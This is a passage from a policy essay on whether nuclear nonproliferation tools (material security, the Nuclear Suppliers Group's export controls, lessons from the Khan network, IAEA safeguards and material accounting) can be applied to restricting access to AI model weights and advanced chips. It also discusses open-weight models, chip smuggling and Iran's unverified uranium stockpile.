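Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons targeted a few dozen governments. Bleek counted 31 states that ever explored building them. Other governments knew who these states were, had embassies in their capitals and could watch their factories from space. A model's weights are useful to any firm, criminal gang or individual with a suitable computer, and no government has a list of all these potential users.

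The record of denying terrorists nuclear weapons is good so far. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon or enough fissile material to make one, though at least two have tried. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with some trained scientists, bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, partly in the hope of mining uranium there. The effort failed, and in 1995 the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in the 1990s, and Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists in 2001.

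People usually credit this record to the security of fissile material. The Nth Country Experiment suggested that a few good physicists could design a bomb, but they argue that no terrorist group can run an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor in secret. A group would have to steal or buy the material from a state, and states can guard what they have. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid for better fences, locks and accounting at former Soviet sites and helped to remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors in many countries.

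In 1992 a worker at a plant near Moscow was found to have stolen about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, which was about 6 per cent of the IAEA's significant quantity. To collect enough for a bomb, he would have had to keep stealing for years, and each theft would have been another chance to catch him. A thief who copies a model's complete weights does not need to steal again.

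*Superintelligence Strategy* credits export controls with helping make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare, and its nonproliferation plan applies the same logic to AI. But security may deserve less credit than it gets. Few terrorist groups have wanted a nuclear weapon, most have found guns and ordinary explosives good enough, and nobody can count the attempts that guards discouraged. Even so, the physical explanation for the rarity of nuclear terrorism is strong, because every group that did want a bomb needed material that only states had.

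Attackers who want AI do not depend on states in that way, because they can download a model and run it for little money. When AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, a long attempt at the developers' list prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Prices like these would not deter a gang, or even most individuals.

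### What denial can still keep

Denial still keeps the best models away from most attackers, at least for a time. In the simulated attack, which had 32 steps and which the researchers estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until about the eleventh step and then stalled. The researchers think they may slightly underestimate the open models, since they made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, so a real one would be harder to attack. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

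The size of the strongest open models is another obstacle. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading Kimi K3 at one byte per weight would take at least 35 of them, not counting the extra memory the model needs to run. Few gangs own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or break into someone else's. In the second October breach at Fireworks, the intruders ran their own program on the company's development machines. The obstacle also shrinks as smaller models improve.

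Weights that have never left the developer can stay protected if few people can reach them and the developer guards them as seriously as governments guard plutonium. In the table of invented risks, three holders with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent each would probably keep a model private for as long as it mattered. Security cannot protect a model once its developer has published the weights.

Late access may also be less dangerous than early access. AISI's researchers, like Toner, treat the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Weights don't degrade, but their usefulness changes as the world adapts. An attacker who downloads a model with the same ability a year later finds fewer unpatched machines.

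This works only where somebody adapts. A software update doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. It also matters whether attackers or defenders make better use of open models. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack on itself. Because it ran the model on its own machines, none of the attacker's data or the stolen passwords left the company (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is probably right about organisations with good engineers, like his own, but most of the likely victims are more like the hospital.

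### The argument that denial cannot work

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case against AI nonproliferation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call it infeasible because the knowledge needed to train capable models is widespread, and states and rich companies can afford the cost. As the cost falls, enforcement would have to cover more and more people, until only draconian measures would work. They also call it brittle, because if a society relies on keeping models away from attackers, one leak or one new developer would remove its protection all at once. Such a society would also have neglected defences that work whoever has the model, such as secure software and screening of DNA orders.

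The charge of brittleness is the stronger of the two. When North Korea tested a bomb, the barriers facing every other country stayed as high as before. But once an AI model's file is public, anyone can copy it, so denial fails for everyone at once, and the people who believed in it will have prepared the least. This is, however, an objection to relying on denial alone. A government that uses the delay to build defences, as Toner recommends, loses less when the delay ends. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments rarely do this, because a threat that seems to be under control attracts no money. That is a judgement about politics, though Western experts' failure to notice centrifuge programmes in poorer countries offers some support for it.

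Denial can delay the spread of dangerous AI, but it cannot permanently prevent it. Developers already keep their best models private, three to ten months ahead of public ones, for commercial reasons and without a treaty. Nobody has shown that governments could extend this lead to several years. They would need the agreement of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models, and those companies gain users and influence from publishing them.

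Klyman and Piliero think governments could control who builds the most advanced models, because so few countries make the chips, but that it will be "next to impossible" to stop a model from spreading once it exists. They would rather set rules for behaviour, and they cite the pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. Such rules can restrain governments, which have reputations and trade to protect, but they do very little to restrain ransomware gangs.

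Gomes goes further and argues that restriction can make things worse. If governments limit access to open weights without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules, where more of their activity would be harder to see. He is particularly concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips, so for much of the world a small downloaded model is the most realistic way to have its own AI system.

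Gomes's evidence for displacement is thinner than his evidence about who has chips. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had proof that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. That shows that people get around workplace rules for convenience, but it is little evidence of whether people with no access to a dangerous model would find an equally dangerous one elsewhere. If the substitute is weaker or older, restriction has still delayed them. Gomes also accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where someone can supervise them. A government could follow this advice and still restrict the few models with the most dangerous abilities, while leaving small ones alone.

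His solution is to publish weights widely and build the safeguards into the chips. New AI chips would carry secure modules that record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and limit a chip that fails to check in. He acknowledges that older chips without such modules would stay in use for years and that the scheme needs the cooperation of a few companies, mainly Nvidia and TSMC. But he also describes people running compressed open models on consumer hardware, away from any cloud company's monitoring. His rules would apply to data-centre chips, so they would miss the laptops on which many of these models run.

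## Supplier controls: how exporters slowed weapons programmes, and where the controls leaked

A government that cannot make fissile material by itself can try to buy a plant that makes it, or the machines to build one. From the 1950s, a few industrial countries sold nuclear technology abroad with few conditions. In the 1970s, they began to agree on what they would refuse to sell and what conditions to set on other sales.

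### What the exporters agreed

The NPT lets members sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material to states without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply. The treaty does not say which equipment that is, so in 1971 several members set up a committee to decide. The committee published its list in September 1974 (Strulak 1993, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). It became known as the trigger list because selling anything on it triggered a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty also had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, and could resell them only on the same terms.

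India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada without safeguards. France, a major exporter, was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not join a committee tied to the treaty. The United States therefore invited France, the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Canada to private talks in London, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

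By 1977 the group had 15 members and common guidelines. Members adopted the trigger list with small additions and applied it to sales to any state without nuclear weapons, whether or not it had joined the NPT. They also promised restraint in selling enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The guidelines remain voluntary, and 48 governments now take part, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

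### Why competitors agreed

Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed, buyers could play one seller off against another, and a seller that insisted on strict terms could expect to lose the contract. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), by the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, shows how well India did this. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviet Union was offering. American firms went on to build India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first reprocessing plant. Britain, afraid of losing out to France and the United States, supplied the design for India's first research reactor.

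Common export rules removed the risk that a supplier would lose business to one with weaker conditions. French officials rejected any formal institution but were willing to harmonise export terms for that reason. The United States and the Soviet Union also had a security motive, since neither wanted its allies or neighbours to have the bomb.

Gheorghe argues that such a cartel works only when rivalry between the great powers is mild. She counts seven new nuclear states between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were too hostile to regulate the market together, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. The pattern fits her theory, but Hymans explains largely the same cases by bad management, and the NPT came into force at nearly the same time as the drop. Her case studies are better evidence than the totals because they show buyers using competition to get better terms.

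*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to explain why the agreement of the 1970s was also incomplete. Most members wanted to sell only to states that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, but France would agree to require safeguards only on the exported items. President Carter's administration then turned to a separate international study of reprocessing, and the group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Strulak, who chaired its 1992 meeting, blames some suppliers' commercial interests for the gap.

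In the meantime, American pressure on individual suppliers helped limit exports. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* lists proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. In all five cases, the United States stopped at least part of the sale or secured tighter safeguards on it.

### Iraq's shopping and the dual-use list

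The trigger list covered goods made for nuclear work, but not dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength steel, which are ordinary industrial products that also suit a weapons programme. Iraq bought these in the 1980s and used them to try to make what it could not buy.

*Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) reconstructs this effort in unusual detail, because after the 1991 Gulf War the UN made Iraq explain its purchases and inspectors checked its answers against suppliers' records. Iraq's engineers knew they could not make centrifuge parts accurately enough, so they set out to buy parts for 50 centrifuges in Europe, along with the machinery to make more. They gave drawings of single components to four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, sometimes asking for the part as a sample to test a machine tool they were ordering.

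Small companies were easy to recruit. H&H Metalform, a seven-person German firm, had sales of about 1 million marks in 1984. In 1987 Iraq offered it a contract worth 27.4 million marks for machines to make missile tubes. When German banks would not lend H&H the money to start work, an Iraqi company lent it 5.5 million marks and took a half share in it. H&H later introduced the Iraqis to German centrifuge experts and agreed to supply a machine for making centrifuge rotors.

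Some sellers seem to have guessed what their equipment was for. Two larger German firms offered Iraq a foundry for about $120 million, supposedly for melting tungsten. Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation, recalled that the firms said they knew the purpose was not peaceful and helped look for cover stories. Iraq declined the offer after he reported that the firms did not believe its story. This is only his account, but it suggests that fear of exposure could stop a purchase that the export rules had not.

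The controls made Iraq's project slower and more awkward but did not stop it. Albright reports that in the two decades before he wrote, states seeking the bomb had little success buying complete enrichment or reprocessing plants, so they bought parts, drawings and materials instead. Before the war, Iraq did not expect to have a working group of 500 centrifuges until 1996, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

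The discovery of Iraq's programme finally persuaded the suppliers to act. They met again in March 1991, and in April 1992 the group, by then 27 governments, adopted a second list of about 65 dual-use items. In the same period France dropped its old objection and joined the NPT, and the group agreed to make significant new nuclear sales only to buyers with safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

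Under the dual-use rules, officials deciding on a licence first check whether the item meets the specification on the control list. Inverters, for example, change the frequency of an electrical supply and are used in lifts and factory motors, but only some reach the high frequencies that suit a centrifuge. If the item meets the specification, officials consider the nonproliferation record of the buyer's country, ask for a statement of what the goods are for, and may demand a promise about resale. They must refuse the licence if the goods are for a nuclear explosive or a nuclear plant without safeguards, if the risk of diversion is unacceptable, or if the sale would otherwise work against nonproliferation.

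Most of these controls depend on judgement and on information from the buyer, who may be lying. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also never agreed to ban the most sensitive exports. In 2004 President Bush proposed banning sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have it, but the suppliers could not reach consensus, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

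### How much foreign help mattered

If controls work, states that got help anyway should have done better than those that did not. Kroenig (2009) tested this in *Importing the Bomb*, using records for 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as sensitive if a state supplied weapons-grade material in quantity, helped to design or build a bomb, or helped to build a plant that could make fissile material. The table lists his twelve recipients and adds the outcome for each.

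| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Bomb in 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | No bomb |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Bomb by about 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | No bomb |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | No bomb |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | No bomb |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | No bomb |
| Iran | 1984–95 | China, Pakistan | No bomb |
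| Algeria | 1986 | China | No bomb |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | No bomb |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | First test in 2006 |

After allowing for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, Kroenig found that sensitive help raised a state's risk of getting the bomb about eightfold, an increase of 711 per cent. Among states that already had a weapons programme, the risk was still more than four times as high with such help. Recipients did not have to design everything themselves, and sometimes they also got help from experienced people. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was running.

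The size of the effect is uncertain because only three recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, acquired weapons in the period Kroenig studied. Suppliers also did not choose recipients at random. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar states that got no help, and the estimated effect grew. But matching cannot account for ambitions that states kept hidden, which was also a problem in estimating the treaty's effect.

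France, which held out longest against stricter rules, appears five times in the list of suppliers. The only two recipients whose first help came after the 1992 reforms got it from Pakistan, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that states help others towards the bomb when it would constrain an enemy and hold back when it would threaten themselves, and that poverty and greed matter less than most analysts assume. If he is right, a supplier group can settle quarrels over market share more easily than it can restrain a member that wants its customer to have the bomb.

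Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially when they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised these chances. This implies that Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme of civil nuclear aid, spread the ability to build weapons even though it was meant to discourage them. India is the clearest example, since it made the plutonium for its first nuclear test with a Canadian reactor, American heavy water and reprocessing technology of American origin.

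*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, and it lists 28 that never did. This can be true alongside Fuhrmann's result, because a country can receive training and a research reactor without building a power station. A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to sign cooperation agreements, which would inflate the effect Fuhrmann found.

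Civil sales can also give the supplier influence. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, while 31 ran nuclear power programmes. *Supply to Deny* argues that studies like Fuhrmann's obscure how nuclear supply has helped nonproliferation. On this evidence, civil help seems most dangerous when the supplier attaches few conditions, as Canada and the United States did with India.

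### The Khan network

Pakistan decided to build a bomb in about 1972. A. Q. Khan was then working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. In 1974 he gained access to classified centrifuge designs, and the next year he returned to Pakistan to run its enrichment programme. France told Pakistan in 1977 that it was cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant, so enrichment using the stolen designs became Pakistan's main route to the bomb.

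Khan knew which European firms supplied Urenco, and he bought from them. By 1976 British officials had learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters and understood that it was planning centrifuges. The suppliers' group had no rule on dual-use goods and soon stopped meeting, so Britain had to ask other governments and manufacturers one at a time to refuse sales. In October 1978, a year in which Pakistan had working centrifuges, an official at the Department of Trade was still worrying about how controls would affect ordinary exports. Pakistan also bought through front companies in places such as Japan and Singapore. Khan later said these companies charged commissions of 15 to 25 per cent.

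Khan then used his buying network to sell centrifuge technology. Iran received centrifuge drawings through a middleman in about 1987 and bought about 2,000 components. North Korea received designs, a few assembled centrifuges and a shopping list for thousands more, mostly in the late 1990s. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. In 2000 it ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, and the parts began to arrive in December 2002.

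The network also dealt in bomb designs. Libya later handed over drawings of an old Chinese weapon. Investigators found computer files containing plans for a smaller, more advanced warhead in the possession of the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could establish whether other copies existed.

American and British intelligence had been watching Khan's network. In October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, taking the blame himself. Kroenig, speaking at the Wilson Center, argued that Khan had acted with his government's support, and that senior Pakistani officials wanted to make trouble for the United States by arming its enemies.

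Asterisk argues that the export controls held up surprisingly well despite this, and what happened to Khan's customers partly supports that view. Only North Korea, of them, got a bomb, and it had already made plutonium in its own reactor before the main shipments arrived. Iran got a large enrichment programme but has not built a weapon.

Libya had been trying to build centrifuges since the early 1980s and had help from a European expert, but it never made one that worked. In January 2004 inspectors found its advanced centrifuge parts, and the equipment for a machine shop to make more, still in their boxes. Designs and parts were apparently not enough without engineers who could use them. Pakistan succeeded with similar designs, but it had more capable people and, later, Chinese help. Kroenig's results are consistent with this, since a substantial industrial base raised the likelihood of getting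 the bomb far more than sensitive help did. Libya is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because most of its advanced parts had arrived within the previous year or so, and it gave them up before it had much time to use them.

### Whether the same condition holds for AI chips

The nuclear controls worked best when few countries made the goods, all of them wanted to refuse sales, and the buyer could not make the goods itself. When any of these conditions was weak, buyers could get around the controls. If Kemp is right, many states no longer needed foreign suppliers by the 1980s.

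A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of advanced chips. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, controls therefore need the cooperation of only a small group of allies. That group includes every supplier of the most advanced chips, whereas France was once outside the group of cooperating nuclear suppliers.

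Few companies make these chips, but many server builders, distributors and cloud companies resell them or rent them out, and any of these may be as short of money or scruples as H&H was. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could carry out three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time.

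Such a wide range shows how little is known about the trade. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the 2024 judgement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant". Smuggled chips are also more useful to a buyer than smuggled centrifuge parts. If Libya had received AI servers instead of centrifuge parts, a few competent technicians could have had them running in days.

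The argument for chip controls is weakest in assuming that suppliers share an interest in refusing sales. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with those rules, but it reversed the decision that summer. On the day the Justice Department announced its smuggling case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

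Such sales earn money that pays for research, and they may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, as reactor buyers depended on imported fuel. But changing the rules so often makes it harder to persuade the Netherlands or Japan to give up sales of their own. The nuclear suppliers agreed on common terms partly so that no country would lose business by refusing a sale, whereas the leading supplier of chips is now loosening its terms. Gheorghe's theory is also discouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against new nuclear states, while the chip controls are aimed at China, the other great power in AI.

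Refusal also encourages the buyer to make its own chips, and China is far more capable than Libya, though still well behind in quantity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026).

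Chinese chips are catching up sooner in running models than in training them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This shows that a company cut off from the best chips can serve customers with domestic ones, and the code DeepSeek has published should make that easier for others. It does not show that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model as cheaply as Nvidia's.

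Export controls on chips probably still slow China at the frontier of AI, because it cannot yet make enough good chips. They do much less against a criminal group, because a licensing officer is unlikely to notice it. A server with eight chips looks the same whether it is going to a hospital or a gang, unlike the specialised goods that dealers sold to Iraq or Libya.

### Suppliers of models

Companies that sell or give away AI models are also suppliers, but they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could apply something like the dual-use tests to its customers, but a company that publishes its model's weights has no customers to question.

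France joined the London talks in return for equal terms for all suppliers, so that none would lose sales. A similar bargain might appeal to AI companies that charge for access, but it would appeal less to the Chinese companies that give their models away to win users from better-known rivals.

An agreement might still come after an attack that everyone could trace to an open model, much as the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But it could cover only later models, not the one used in the attack.

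## Inspection: how nuclear safeguards detect cheating, and whether AI work can be inspected

Exporters have to trust what customers say the goods are for, and Iraq's buyers lied. Inspectors can check such claims afterwards. Under the NPT, the IAEA compares what a state reports about its nuclear material with what inspectors find. Any agreement to deny certain actors access to dangerous AI would need a similar check, but AI work gives inspectors much less to compare.

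### How the IAEA checks a state

A state without nuclear weapons first declares its nuclear material and describes each plant that handles it, including the layout, what goes in and out, and where the operator measures the material. Inspectors use this description to work out where someone could remove material. They also visit the plant to check that the description is accurate.

Each plant's operator records all the nuclear material that arrives and leaves, and takes stock at intervals, usually once a year. Inspectors check the stocktaking by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. The agency also compares the shipments that one plant reports sending with those that another reports receiving.

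Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera above a fuel pool records whatever people lift out of it. Neither stops a theft, but they spare inspectors from measuring everything again. When a reactor runs for 18 months without refuelling, for example, inspectors can rely on the seal they put on its core.

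Inspectors plan their work assuming that the operator may be cheating. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists the usual methods, which are falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection, and obstructing the inspectors.

Inspectors also look for traces of undeclared work. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. A single particle can show that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level, but not how much material there was. Such traces are hard to clean up. After Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, Syria cleared the site, but samples that inspectors took the next year still contained particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared.

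These steps mostly cover plants that a state has declared to the agency. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA drew up in 1997, extends the search to the rest of the country. A state that accepts it reports on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and some research that uses no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit other places at short notice. If the agency finds no sign of hidden work, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can normally reach that conclusion only about declared material.

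The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, the kind the NPT requires, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. For 75 states, the agency drew its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Its staff carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities that year (IAEA, 2025). Coverage is still growing slowly. Somalia and Guinea brought comprehensive agreements into force in 2026, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

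### Amounts and deadlines

The agency plans its inspections around significant quantities of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (defined as at least 20 per cent uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the state has a workshop ready and has already built and tested every other component.

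| Starting material | Time to make the metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

These times determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA 2025). A month can be too long, because a fully prepared state that started with uranium metal could have its weapon parts ready in ten days, before a monthly visit. The one-month goal works best against a state that still has other work to do, as most would.

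### What the accounts can show

When the operator takes stock, the books should balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power reactor, the fuel comes in whole assemblies that inspectors can count, so the difference between the recorded and actual inventory should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, some material sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement is slightly off, so an honest operator will almost never get exactly zero.

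Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would extract about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel at full capacity. If a plant of that size opened the year with 500 kilograms, received 8,000, shipped 7,900 and closed with 540, it would have 60 kilograms unaccounted for. That is enough for seven bombs, but the plant may not have lost any plutonium. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 1 per cent at such plants, which here means 80 kilograms. With an error of that size, an honest plant would show a shortage or surplus of 60 kilograms or more in about 45 years out of 100.

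Inspectors therefore need a rule for when to raise the alarm. If they do so at 1.65 times the typical error, or 132 kilograms, an honest plant will set off a false alarm only about one year in twenty. But a real loss of exactly 132 kilograms would trip the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. To catch a thief 19 times out of 20, the loss must be larger by another 1.65 times the error. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is then

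3.3 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 264 kg

or 33 significant quantities. Somebody who took 8 kilograms a year from this plant would be invisible in the accounts.

Accounting detects losses more easily at smaller plants. The same formula gives the largest plant size at which accounting can detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year. The table uses the errors that the agency considers achievable in normal operation.

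| Type of plant | Expected error | Largest yearly throughput at which the accounts reveal one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel manufacture | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel manufacture | 0.5% | 480 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |

The uranium rows use the 75-kilogram figure, on the assumption that the plant handles only uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. They don't cover a plant that secretly raises the enrichment level, which inspectors look for by taking samples.

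Balancing the material accounts more often helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. In one month the large reprocessing plant handles about 667 kilograms, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect falls to 22 kilograms. It helps less against small thefts every month, especially if the scales are always wrong in the same direction, because such errors add up instead of cancelling out. At big plants the agency therefore depends on cameras, instruments fixed to the pipes and on-site inspectors to show that nobody removed anything, even when the accounts cannot rule out a loss.

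### What inspectors missed and what they found

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors near Baghdad and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was running a weapons programme in places it had not declared, some on the same site as the reactors. The agency had the right to request inspections elsewhere but had never used it to look for a hidden plant, and it had little information about where to look. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that the programme exposed gaps such as undeclared sites and purchases abroad.

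Declared material was not entirely safe either. Iraq later admitted that after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, it had planned to extract highly enriched uranium from IAEA-inspected reactor fuel and rush to make one bomb. The Gulf War interrupted the plan.

Inspectors at first had more success in North Korea. When its safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Laboratories tested the inspectors' samples and found that the plutonium and the leftover waste did not match. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more than once, but the samples could not show whether it was hiding grams or kilograms. The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected the waste was, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, though it suspended that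 decision and did not withdraw until 2003.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran did not yet have to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about Natanz, because the rule then required a state to send design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. Iran later accepted a stricter rule, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one, but stopped applying it in February 2021. Samples taken in 2003 contained highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later judged that this was largely true. That finding helped uncover A. Q. Khan's sales.

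The wider access of the Additional Protocol has produced at least one clear success. South Korea brought its protocol into force in 2004 and, while preparing its first report under the new rules, disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to about 77 per cent four years earlier. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but an agency that inspected only declared plants would probably never have learned of it.

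States that cheated mostly did so at sites inspectors weren't visiting. This was partly a success for inspection, because governments that couldn't use their civil plants had to build secret ones, which cost more and risked exposure. But the agency often needed exiles, defectors and intelligence services to tell it where to look.

Reform has also tended to follow scandals, and Allison and Herzog point out that monitoring improves in bursts. Iraq's secret nuclear program led to the Additional Protocol, and Khan's sales prompted governments to combine trade and shipping records to find buyers. The protocol took six years to write after the Gulf War, and in 2024, 45 states with comprehensive agreements still had no such protocol in force.

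### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors can only work where a government lets them in. When Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites began in June 2025, the agency stopped its inspections, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn its staff. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to some sites. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant still under construction, according to Newsday. New attacks on 28 February stopped inspections again.

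Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power reactor, in June and September 2026. It runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent and is probably the nuclear site in Iran that worries other governments least.

The main concern is Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the stockpile, so the estimate is reliable for that date. The agency now says it cannot give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within one month, but it has not been able to check this stockpile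 for almost eighteen months.

Diplomats and analysts think much of the material survived the strikes. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in commercial satellite pictures of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was there.

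The agency knows even less about a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops that make them in February 2021.

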